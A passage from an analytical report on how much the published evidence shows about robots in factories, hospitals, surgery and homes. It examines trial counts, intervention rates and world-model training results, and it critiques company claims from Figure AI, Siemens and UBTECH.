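Mootz and colleagues checked 2,500 cases in which the ball in the maze braked, and it always came to rest without a later collision. Their statistical guarantee requires that the fallback action, here braking, keeps a safe system safe. Stopping does not meet that condition in many kitchen tasks.

In the clearest example, the ordinary policy held a pan of wax on the hotplate, so a safeguard that froze the arm would not have stopped the wax from overheating. The safer action was to lift the pan. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model to predict thermal images as well as ordinary ones, though it received only ordinary images as input. Its safety policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although often earlier than necessary.

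Stopping the robot can also be useless or harmful, depending on when it happens. Once someone has yanked an open bag upwards by its closed end, the sweets will fall out even if the arm halts. A bottle stopped halfway through a pour keeps pouring. If the glass robot pins a worker's hand against the rack, holding its position keeps pressing on the hand, and opening the gripper might drop a glass on it.

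A latent safety filter can in principle learn a different response for each of these situations, but it learns them in the same world model whose errors make a safeguard necessary. An engineer can instead write the responses by hand, but only for situations that someone has anticipated and that the robot's sensors can detect.

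## Robots at work in factories and what their numbers prove

A robot that completes 50 trials without a failure could still fail in 5.8% of attempts. Most laboratory results for robot arms come from 50 or fewer trials. Factories can supply far more, because a robot there repeats one job hundreds of times a shift. To interpret the results, readers also need to know what counted as a failure and how often a person helped.

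### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it gets through n attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the upper 95% confidence limit, the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

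which for large n is close to p = 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If one attempt fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. At 100 glasses an hour, the glass robot would need 300 hours for 30,000 placements, or seven and a half weeks of eight-hour shifts.

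The policy would have to stay the same throughout. If engineers retrained it every week, each version would place only 4,000 glasses, and a week without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,300. Data from earlier versions would still have some value, especially about the gripper and the motors, but engineers wouldn't know how much until they checked that the new policy behaves like the old one. Frequent changes are normal in this business. The American robot maker Figure AI sends new capabilities to its working robots every week, according to *Figure AI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

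The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. The robot arm in DayDreamer whose performance collapsed at sunrise could have passed thousands of trials at night without revealing this weakness.

PIABOT Robotics told Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that its G2 robot had completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error (*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). That record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.13%, or about three failures per shift. The robot would need just over 13 such error-free shifts in a row to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

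Even this reading is generous, because it assumes the company decided in advance which trial to report. A robot that averaged one error per shift would complete more than a third of its shifts without an error, so a company that ran several trials and publicised the best one could easily report a perfect shift.

### Interventions per hour

A success rate leaves out what happened after each failure. Two robots can have the same rate even if one picks up the boxes it drops, losing a few seconds each time, while the other waits for a person to leave other work and come over.

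The intervention rate measures how much human help a robot needs. If a robot needs r interventions an hour and each occupies a person for m minutes, it takes up rm/60 of that person's time. Six two-minute interventions an hour take up a fifth of it, so one person could look after five robots at most, and fewer in practice because some robots would have to wait. With one two-minute intervention every two hours, the same person could in theory look after 60. Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, says in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026) that his company cares most about cycle time and human intervention.

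Intervention rates can mislead too. Supervisors sometimes stop a robot that would have recovered, because they are nervous, or miss real failures through inattention. A slow robot has fewer interventions per hour because it attempts less, so the rate means little without the number of tasks completed. The worst gap for the glass robot is that the rate leaves out chipped glasses nobody notices.

### Two weeks in Erlangen

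In April 2026, at the Hannover Messe trade fair, Siemens (2026) presented a test of a humanoid robot at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot, HMND 01 Alpha, has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base. It took totes (storage crates) from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and put them down where workers could collect them. Siemens reported 60 tote moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90% for autonomous picking and placing.

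At 60 moves an hour, a robot makes 480 moves in an eight-hour shift, so a 90% success rate would mean 48 failures, or one every ten minutes. If the 60 moves include only successful ones, the robot would make about 533 attempts and fail 53 times. The true number of failures may be much lower, since "above 90%" could also mean 99%, or about five failures a shift.

The robot's maker, the British company Humanoid (2026), had already published a fuller statement in January. It describes a two-week deployment on site, after development work on a physical copy of the workplace. It also reports continuous autonomous work for "more than 30 minutes", a result that Siemens left out in April. The Next Web (2026) reported that the robot had handled the task autonomously for over eight hours, but the eight-hour figure was for uptime, which usually means the time a machine is available for work, whether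 or not people help it.

Half an hour is also easy to achieve. At one move a minute, it takes 30 successes in a row. A robot that succeeded 90% of the time would complete any particular run of 30 only about 4% of the time, but such a run could begin at many points in a shift. If failures were independent, the robot would complete at least one half-hour without a failure in about nine shifts out of ten. Humanoid doesn't specify whether half an hour was typical or the best run. If it was the best, the result doesn't show that the success rate was much higher than 90%.

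Humanoid also reports an overall and an autonomous success rate without defining either. The overall rate presumably includes moves that a person helped complete. If so, the difference between the two would indicate how much help the robot needed, but Humanoid gives both only as "above 90%".

The companies probably had enough data to report a more precise success rate. In June, Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026) put the robot's operating time at more than eight hours a day. Ten working days at the reported speed would yield 4,800 moves, enough to estimate a success rate near 90% to within a percentage point. The trial shows that a mobile robot can move two sizes of crate at a useful speed in a working factory. It is unclear whether the robot saved any labour, because neither company gives the number of interventions or the speed of a person doing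 the same job.

### Ten months at Spartanburg

The most extensive published record comes from BMW's plant at Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure AI's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, loaded sheet metal in 2025. The robot moved parts from a rack to a fixture, and conventional robots then welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. BMW Group, the customer, gives nearly the same figures. This makes them more credible, although BMW also had an interest in presenting its pilot as a success.

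The totals represent less work than they seem to. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, one for each of the 30,000 cars in the title. BMW mentions ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and a ten-month period, which together would total more than 2,000 hours. The reported 1,250 hours equal 125 such shifts, or 25 weeks, and Figure AI refers to "six months of daily runtime". Assembly Magazine (2025) counts two robots in the pilot, so each may have worked only part of that time.

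The total hours and cycles give an average of 150 seconds of running time per cycle, but the plant required a cycle of 84 seconds. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, practising, or standing still while someone fixed a problem. Only the last would count against the robot, and the published totals are not detailed enough to show which explanation is right.

Figure AI defined the right measures. It aimed to load all three parts correctly, each within 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and to have no interventions, meaning that nobody had to pause or reset the robot. It hasn't published the result for either measure. Komersant's *The robots worked at the BMW plant for less than a year* reported the target of over 99% accuracy as if the robot had achieved it. Even at that accuracy, up to 2.4 cycles could be faulty in an average shift of 240, and up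 to 300 over the whole deployment. If there had been no interventions in all 1,250 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every 417 hours, which would be an excellent record. Without a published count, it could be anywhere between that and several an hour.

Independent reporting gives another reason to look for counts. In February 2025, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman said that only one robot was working at any given time, and that it was practising outside production hours (Del Rey, 2025, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*). It moved to live production sometime in March, still on the same single task. The later totals show that the deployment grew into real work, but the company's description would have badly misled anyone relying on it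 in February.

The forearm was the part that failed most often. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small, hot space, along with a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure AI removed the board and the moving cables from its next model. Faults like this one appear only after long use, so a trial of 50 attempts is too short to reveal them. Figure AI has not published how many forearms failed or after how many hours.

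BMW Group chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff had experience with new technology. The robot placed its parts inside a contained work cell, and sheet metal tolerates a firm grip far better than a wine glass does. BMW's conclusion that humanoids can "safely" perform precise, repetitive work therefore applies to a place that engineers had arranged for machines, and is weak evidence about a kitchen counter where a worker reaches into the rack.

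#### A harder job for the next model

In 2026, the successor, Figure 03, began a less orderly task at the same plant. Torka writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes parts that have shifted, turned or partly covered one another, so the robot has to correct its movements as it goes. The robot also pulls a heavy cart on swivel wheels.

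Figure AI calls this a first demonstration and gives no success or intervention rate. The predecessor's 1,250 hours provide little evidence about the new system, because the robot, hands, software and task have all changed. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that one robot works for four to five hours on a charge, and then a second can take over. A BMW spokesperson told the magazine that the aim at this stage is to validate the application and gather experience, and gave no target number of robots.

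BMW is taking the same cautious approach in Leipzig with AEON, Hexagon's wheeled humanoid. The company evaluated AEON on paper and in a laboratory, then tested it briefly at the plant in December 2025. It planned a further test from April 2026, before a pilot in the summer. Robert told Koetsier that one of AEON's jobs for BMW is carrying a spoiler from one production line to another.

### UBTECH's half-speed workers

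The most informative figure for UBTECH, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen, comes from its chief brand officer, Michael Tam. He told the Financial Times that the Walker S2 robot was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The Irish Times carried the interview as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). No method was published, but a company has little reason to understate its own product, so the claim deserves more trust than most in this field.

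A robot can make up for some of its slower pace by working longer hours. At 50% of a person's rate, it would match an eight-hour shift in 16 hours. At 30%, it would do only 7.2 hours' worth of a person's work in 24 hours. The percentage can combine time lost to slow movement, failed attempts and waiting for help, each of which needs a different remedy.

Sales don't prove that the robots are productive. Tam said that manufacturers were racing to order them to avoid falling behind competitors. TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* quotes his example, the fear that the carmaker BYD would be left behind if Tesla put its own humanoids to work. A company that buys for this reason may want experience with the robots more than their output.

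The number of robots at work is also uncertain. In November 2025, UBTECH (2025) announced that it had delivered the first several hundred Walker S2s and had a target of 500 for the year. But Mondo, a Montenegrin news site summarising a report in *Nature*, says UBTECH claims to have deployed more than 1,000 robots in factories during 2025. Deliveries may have accelerated sharply at the end of the year, or the two figures may count different things. *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says the company's partnerships with large technology firms have so far been limited to pilots and concept tests.

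Remote operation makes the productivity figures even harder to interpret. According to Mondo, many humanoids in industry work in practice as remotely controlled assistants. When a robot cannot finish a task, a remote operator takes over, and the company records the episode as training data. This is a sensible way to collect examples of failure, but if the company counts these tasks as complete, its success rate measures the robot and the operator together.

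UBTECH's accounts of its deployments mostly list tasks. The company describes a Walker S2 at a wind-turbine factory owned by SANY RE removing sleeves from bolts, sorting the bolts onto conveyors and carrying full trays to storage racks. An earlier model, the Walker S Lite, worked for 21 consecutive days at a plant of the carmaker Zeekr, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from that duration without also knowing how many attempts the robot made and how often people took over.

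TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that UBTECH unveiled its newest model, the Walker S3, on 29 November 2026 and promotes its longer operating time. An eight-hour battery lets a robot stay switched on for a shift, but battery life doesn't measure how much of that shift the robot spends working without help.

### Cloth in Chinese garment factories

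Cloth is harder for robots to handle than crates or sheet metal because it slides, folds and stretches. Aitu, a company in Zhejiang Province, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric, lift them, lay them flat and line them up for sewing. Xinhua reports production trials at three Chinese clothing manufacturers. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, compared handling fabric to picking up tofu, which deforms under too much force and slips away under too little.

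For one type of product and one type of fabric, Aitu claims a 97% success rate in separating the pieces, and says more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. If a failed separation ended the attempt, about 95 attempts in 100 would produce acceptable work. But the robot or a worker can often try again with the same cloth, which would be impossible with a broken glass, so how much a failure matters depends mainly on which of them has to retry.

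Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. That estimate depends on how often workers have to intervene, because every minute a worker spends helping a robot reduces the saving in wages. Xinhua does not report the number of interventions. Lou said the robots perform individual processes well but cannot run an entire production flow without people.

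Orders have outpaced this evidence. Siemens, which supplies software to the Chinese sewing-machine maker Jack Technology, reports that Jack ordered 2,000 humanoids for garment making in 2026, and calls this the first large-scale deployment in the sector. The order suggests that Jack expects the robots to work, but it isn't a record of their performance.

Xinhua's article also makes a rare comparison between a robot and a human worker. A G2 robot cut threads in the holes of aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker had taken about 18. But 12.9 seconds is the robot's best time, and 18 appears to be the worker's usual one. Comparing average times over a full shift, including stoppages, would be fairer.

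### How the robots learned

None of these deployments is documented as having trained its robots mainly in imagination. For the Erlangen robot, Siemens names Nvidia's Isaac Sim for simulation and Isaac Lab for reinforcement learning and policy training. These tools rely on hand-built physics, although Siemens doesn't specify which parts of the crate-handling policy were learned with them.

Figure AI's approach is closer to imitation. According to Sacra, its Helix system learns from people steering the robot remotely, from logs of robots at work and from internet video of people doing everyday tasks. Figure 03 runs Helix 02, a vision-language-action model. BMW Group reports only that Figure 02 learned its sheet-metal motions in the laboratory and that they transferred to shift work faster than expected. BMW simulates its human workers' movements in a virtual factory, but Automotive Logistics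 reports that the company doesn't currently use those simulations to train Figure's robots.

There is less evidence about the other robots. *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) describes the S3's software as a vision-language-action model. Such models are usually trained first by imitation, and the recorded takeovers would suit that method, but the training could also have included a world model. Hexagon describes AEON's training as a loop between simulation and reality, which could involve hand-written physics, a learned simulator or both.

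The Chinese factories emphasize real data. According to Xinhua, a training centre in Cixi opened in May 2026 with 40 robots and expects to provide more than 90 hours of effective training a day once fully running. That is only about two and a quarter hours per robot, which shows why roboticists want to do more of the practice in imagination.

A factory could test whether imagined practice helps by running two policies on the same robot and job, one trained with imagined practice and one without. It would alternate them between shifts to keep lighting, parts and staff the same for both, and supervisors would not know which policy was running. Suppose one policy needed an average of six interventions per shift and the other four. If interventions occurred independently, about 20 shifts with each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so two months of single-shift work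 would be enough.

Differences in rare damage would take longer to detect. If the glass robot broke 1 glass in 1,000 under one policy and 1 in 2,000 under the other, a restaurant placing 100 glasses an hour would have to run each policy for about 59 eight-hour shifts to have the same chance of telling them apart. It could not retrain either policy during that time.

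## Robots in hospitals and surgery

Robots that operate on patients need more evidence of safety than robots that carry supplies along corridors, because a wrong cut, unlike a late delivery, cannot be undone. Delivery robots already have a record of working in hospitals, but that record is not evidence of whether training in imagination works. Researchers have built several world models for surgery, but have mostly used them to test policies or to generate examples for imitation learning.

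### Deliveries on the wards

TUG, a robot from the company Aethon, moves a medication cart from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. Pharmacy staff load the cart and enter the stops, and nurses unload it. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* reports that TUG cut the mean time from receiving an order to sending it out by 29.6% and saved an estimated $14,100 a year. The measured time ends when the order leaves the pharmacy, so it doesn't include the robot's journey. Nurses also had to sort and store drugs that technicians had previously put away. TUG did not carry controlled drugs or those needed immediately, and faults with the power supply and the carts sometimes put it out of service.

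The building can limit a robot as much as its software does. In a Chinese hospital described in *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, one employee ran two robots that took infusion bags to five wards. The robots had no separate passage and were much slower than people, and staff still made most deliveries by hand. The later *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes robots that took over a substantial part of this work after a hospital opened its second phase. They serve up to four departments per trip and travel at 2 metres a second along preprogrammed routes.

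Hospital staff do not always welcome robots. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of hospital robots, cites several in which the robots increased workload and errors. In one, an employee had stopped giving the robot tasks because it was unreliable. This can distort an intervention rate, since staff do not have to help a robot they no longer use. Acceptance also depends on the ward. According to *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, staff on an acute medical ward barely tolerated a delivery robot because it interrupted their work, while staff in an obstetrics unit responded differently to the same robot.

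There is less evidence about safety. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* found operational figures in three hospital logistics studies and describes the rates of navigation without human help as very high. But a robot can navigate without help and still bump into people. To estimate the risk to patients in corridors, a hospital would have to count collisions and near misses per kilometre, and how often staff had to free a stuck robot.

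*Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate* reports a randomized trial in which robots took measurements from patients receiving radioactive iodine, sparing staff some exposure to radiation. Twelve patients (16.67%, which implies 72 in total) had adverse events, none of them related to the devices. Even if a robot had measured all 72, finding no device-related events would not rule out device-related harm to about 4% of patients.

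### Tissue as a modelling problem

An engineer who simulates an organ by hand has to specify how stiff it is, how it tears and what holds it in place. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that even advanced simulators that support cutting and suturing do not realistically model the mixed materials in organs. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) lists bleeding, electrosurgical smoke and reflections from wet surfaces as further difficulties.

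A world model can learn from video what tissue looks like, but a camera does not record how stiff it is. Two gallbladders may look alike even though one has scar tissue or an unusually placed artery under the surface. Surgeons find out by pulling gently, and what they find differs from patient to patient.

Cutting makes prediction harder still because it turns one object into two, and blood may then cover the edge the robot needs to find. A wrong cut, like a shattered glass, comes close to the worst case of the simulation lemma. Recordings of good surgery contain few wrong cuts, such as a cut to the wrong duct, and nobody can deliberately make them in patients to collect more data.

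### World models as surgical test benches

Zbinden and colleagues, from Nvidia, Johns Hopkins University and Stanford University, built their world model for the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of a widely used surgical robot. The model takes the current camera image and 12 movement commands and predicts the next 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds of video. The researchers used it only to test policies, not to train them.

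The researchers tested three VLAs, each at two stages of training, on four tasks with a needle, thread and a rubber-like practice pad. Each policy made ten attempts per task on the real robot and ten in the world model. The researchers repeated the world-model attempts with different random seeds. Imagined and real success rates correlated at 0.72, but the imagined rates were 14 percentage points too high on average. In some of the world model's videos, for example, the needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it.

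The correlation also varied by task, from 0.84 for tying a knot to 0.47 for handing over the needle. These figures are imprecise because there were only six policy versions per task, but the model would be a poor basis for choosing a handover policy.

The researchers then trained a version without recordings of failure. It overestimated success rates by 32.5 points, more than twice the error of the full model. This is more direct evidence for the value of failure data than Singh's audit of walking robots, because the two versions differed mainly in whether they were trained on failures.

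The result also casts doubt on the team's test with real tissue. For this test, they trained a separate model on about 18 hours of recordings of pig gallbladder operations, which included successes and recoveries but no episodes that ended in failure. One policy succeeded in 8 of 9 trials in the model and 7 of 9 on the robot. These scores differ by one trial, but a model that always showed success would have been off by only two. Zbinden and colleagues call this experiment exploratory.

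### Learning from generated surgery

*Cosmos-H-Surgical* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a world model to produce training data. The model learned from 2,447 clips of surgery and a few recordings of the target robot, then generated videos of a needle being passed between two instruments. A second network estimated the movements in each video, and a VLA learned to imitate those movements, much as in DreamGen.

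Training on generated videos brought the policy's predicted movements closer to those in 40 recorded demonstrations on a rubber pad. The paper's summary describes this as a large improvement on a real surgical robot, but the experiment did not measure how often the policy could pass the needle when it controlled the robot.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared 31 policy designs for removing a rabbit's appendix. They found that designs with smaller errors on recorded movements tended to behave less safely when they controlled a simulated robot. A policy can match the surgeon closely on average and still push an instrument too far at a critical moment.

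*Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that controlled a robot, though only in a physics simulator. The world-action model learned first from surgical video without movement data, then from 10,000 simulated demonstrations. The video training raised average success across four tasks with needles and pegs from 63.5% to 77.8%. In a further test, apparently on moving a peg, the size of this advantage depended on when training stopped.

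| Training steps on demonstrations | Without surgical video | With surgical video |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 41.5 | 52 |
| 80,000 | 65.5 | 86 |
| 120,000 | 71.5 | 34 |
| 160,000 | 79 | 56.5 |

At 80,000 steps, the version trained with video led by about 20 points. Its lead was 7 points when each version is compared at its best. The video-trained version's performance later collapsed, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overfitting, while the version without video was still improving when the test ended. The experiment is stronger evidence that video speeds up learning than that it produces a much more capable surgical policy.

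None of these policies was trained by reinforcement learning inside a world model. A paper by He and colleagues mentions an earlier system, GAS, that applied this method to surgical grasping, and describes such work as limited to narrow tasks. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. Cosmos-H-Dreams generates about 160 frames a second on one workstation graphics card. Its suturing recordings run at ten frames a second, so it can generate suturing video roughly 16 times as fast as real time. Either a policy or a person at a surgical console can steer the instruments in the generated video. However, the released model covers suturing on practice pads, and Gamazo Tejero and colleagues only outline an extension to real operations.

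### Eight gallbladders

The strongest result on tissue came from a robot that learned by imitation. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a dVRK to clip and cut the duct and the artery, a step in gallbladder removal. The robot completed the step without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which had been used in training.

SRT-H has two policies. The upper one takes in camera images and outputs an instruction in words, such as to apply the next clip, and the lower one turns the instruction into movement. If the upper policy detects a mistake, it outputs a correction instead, for example "move the left gripper closer to me". The data set *ImitateCholec* contains more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladder operations, divided into 17 tasks.

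In some demonstrations for *SRT-H* (2025), the people collecting data deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed the robot how to recover, according to the project page. Training in imagination is meant to provide similar practice in recovering from mistakes. ZME Science reports that the SRT-H robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes when the high-level policy redirected it to one.

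Such corrections, like repositioning an open clip applier, work only before the irreversible step, since the robot cannot reattach a cut duct. Eight successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% per procedure. The result also depended on good views of the instruments, since a version of SRT-H without wrist cameras, which Zbinden and colleagues used for comparison, succeeded in only 7 of 9 real attempts.

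The robot worked on organs outside the body and did not open an abdomen or detach the gallbladder from the liver, although ZME Science called the experiment a full operation and Axel Krieger, who led the research, spoke of "eight consecutive pig surgeries" on Science Friday. The tissue was dead, so it did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The policy still performed well when the team added red dye to imitate blood, but this tested only whether it could cope with a change of colour, not with an artery that keeps bleeding over the view until somebody closes it.

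### Operations on living animals

Robots not trained in imagination have also operated on living animals. STAR used hand-engineered planning and markers on the tissue to sew intestine together in four living pigs, and the joins held for the week of observation. Yee and colleagues also cite a system that learned its policies in a simulator and then performed three assisting tasks in a live animal, including holding tissue aside and picking up gauze.

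One research team used its own robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The team attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations in four rabbits. A policy that imitated these demonstrations then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits and completed the operation in three. Four animals are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could lie between about 19% and 99%.

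The policy also relied on the surgeon to select each phase of the operation by pressing a key, because the network meant to recognise the phase from video failed with the endoscope used in the live tests. The cutting instrument could deliver current only if its jaws were closed, the policy had requested current twice in a row, and an operator permitted it. Unlike latent safety filters, these checks do not depend on a world model, so they can still work when the model fails to represent a hazard.

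Yee and colleagues had also recorded 533 demonstrations on dead rabbits, but training on these first did not change any of the policy's decisions in live animals. The researchers see this as an argument for collecting data in living animals. It is also a reason for caution about SRT-H, although a different policy or a larger set of recordings might transfer better.

### What is missing between model and patient

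Surgical robots are common in hospitals. Yee and colleagues report about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, but a surgeon steers the instruments in all of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, which covers research up to March 2026, found mainly simulations and single-task demonstrations, with few clinical studies. The world models in this section have been compared with physical robots only on practice pads and dead organs, and SRT-H has not been tested on living tissue either.

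A useful next experiment would compare two copies of an imitation policy like SRT-H, one trained further in a world model and the other on demonstrations for the same amount of computing time. The team would publish the world model's predictions for both policies before testing them on unseen gallbladders in random order. Assessors who did not know which policy was operating would count tears, misplaced clips and wrong cuts separately from harmless misses.

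If the true success rates were 75% and 90%, the experiment would need about 100 gallbladders per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible with organs from slaughtered pigs, but using 200 live pigs would be hard to justify. A smaller study in live animals could check whether the world model predicts what dead organs cannot show, especially where and how fast tissue bleeds after a cut. Medical device rules would impose further conditions before any trial in people.

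## Robots in kitchens and homes

BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for its Figure 02 pilot, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A family can't do that in its kitchen, where children and pets come in without warning and haven't been trained to keep clear of a moving arm. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* also lists stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a household robot would have to work around.

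Kitchens make handling objects harder too. A wet glass slips from a grip that would hold a dry one, steam from an open dishwasher can fog a camera, and a knife may be hidden under the suds in a sink. Spilled water can make a walking robot fall. A dropped glass can also leave shards on a floor where a toddler crawls, while a piece of sheet metal dropped in a factory usually stays intact.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) treats the differences between homes as the main difficulty, because each home has different objects in different places. A factory robot repeats nearly the same cycle, so a long record at one station is a fair guide to its next shift there. But a robot that has worked for months in one kitchen may fail in another where the cupboards open the other way. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that most demonstrations use robots tuned to specific tasks and settings, and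 advises against assuming that a skill will transfer unless someone has shown it. The most useful tests therefore take place in homes the robot has never entered.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure AI ran the largest such test described here. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid to work there without any new training. The robot ran a model called Helix 2.5. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the counts from the company's results chart.

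| Task | Without human-behaviour data | With human-behaviour data |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure AI's text gives the lower overall rate as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

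According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure AI fixed the scoring rules in advance and evaluated the policies blind. The robot had to finish the whole task, so putting 12 toys in the basket and leaving one under the sofa counted as a failure. An attempt also ended in failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and the four corners of a folded towel had to lie within an inch of each other.

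The company calls these trials "zero-shot", but only the homes and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. It had already learned all three chores from recordings made in other places. Each chore had its own version of the network, which stayed the same in all 30 homes.

The human-behaviour data come from a collection called Index. Леви writes in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that people record everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras, and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. The two policies in the table had the same design and the same recordings of the chores, so the comparison isolates the effect of Index well. The comparison is not evidence about imagination training, because none of the reported training steps involves practice in a world model.

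#### From whole tasks to single objects

Scoring only complete tasks hides how reliably the robot handled each object. If the outcomes for each toy were independent, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 toys would imply about a 94% chance of collecting each one. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel. The robot may have handled objects most reliably when tidying, even though that task had the lowest score, because an attempt succeeded only if the robot collected so many toys. The outcomes were probably not fully independent, since a gap too narrow for the robot could have put several toys out of reach.

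The calculation also makes the benefit of Index look smaller. Success at the whole tidying task rose eightfold, from 5% to 40%, while the estimated failure rate per toy fell roughly threefold, from about 19% to 6%. That is still a large gain, but a robot that placed each glass with 94% reliability would fill a 25-glass rack without a failure only about one time in five.

The 420 trials also had limited variety, because attempts in the same home shared a bed, a sofa or a folding surface. Each chore averaged fewer than five attempts per home. The 56% would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points if all the attempts were independent, but the margin would be closer to 18 points if each home produced nearly the same result every time.

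Figure AI also reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data as an earlier policy to reach the same success rate, and that it was better at repositioning its whole body after a mistake. In a separate experiment, the company trained four models on increasing amounts of Index video and accurately predicted the largest model's error from the results of the smaller ones. That error measures how well the model predicts recorded actions, not how many beds the robot makes. In Yee and colleagues' surgical work, a smaller error of this kind did not lead to safer behaviour.

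#### Soft objects and forgiving scores

Toys, towels and bedding rarely break. When the robot missed the last toy in one of the company's videos, it tried again from another angle, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Trying again works well for a missed toy, but a failed first attempt could break a glass. The robot also took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which matters less in a home than it would in a commercial laundry.

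The published scoring rules contain no separate penalty for damage, so a robot that knocked a lamp off a table while collecting the toys could still succeed if nobody had to step in. The count of 183 failures combines forgotten toys and missed time limits with safety interventions. A family would tolerate many forgotten toys but very few moments when someone had to stop the robot from causing harm.

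The results come from Figure AI itself and have had no independent peer review, as Gulf News notes. But the company published the number of attempts and a strict definition of success, which makes the results much better evidence than its earlier videos.

### A dishwasher in four minutes

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one of those videos, comes much closer to the work of the glass robot. It shows a humanoid unloading a dishwasher, carrying the dishes across a full-sized kitchen, stacking them in cabinets, then reloading the machine and starting it. The run lasts four minutes without human intervention. The robot has touch sensors and cameras in its palms, so it doesn't have to judge its grip entirely from a distance.

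The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 consecutive actions but notes that there are no data on error rates or on how many attempts the filming took. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 61 in about 54% of runs. At 95% per action, it would do so in only about one run in 23. A single successful video is compatible with either rate, but the robot would be much less useful in a home at the lower one.

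According to Infobae, the system shown handling dishes in the video had also learned from data collected where it was going to work. Later trials tested the robot with soft objects in 30 unfamiliar homes but did not include the dishwasher. Figure AI has therefore not publicly tested the robot handling dishes in an unfamiliar home, which is what a customer would need it to do.

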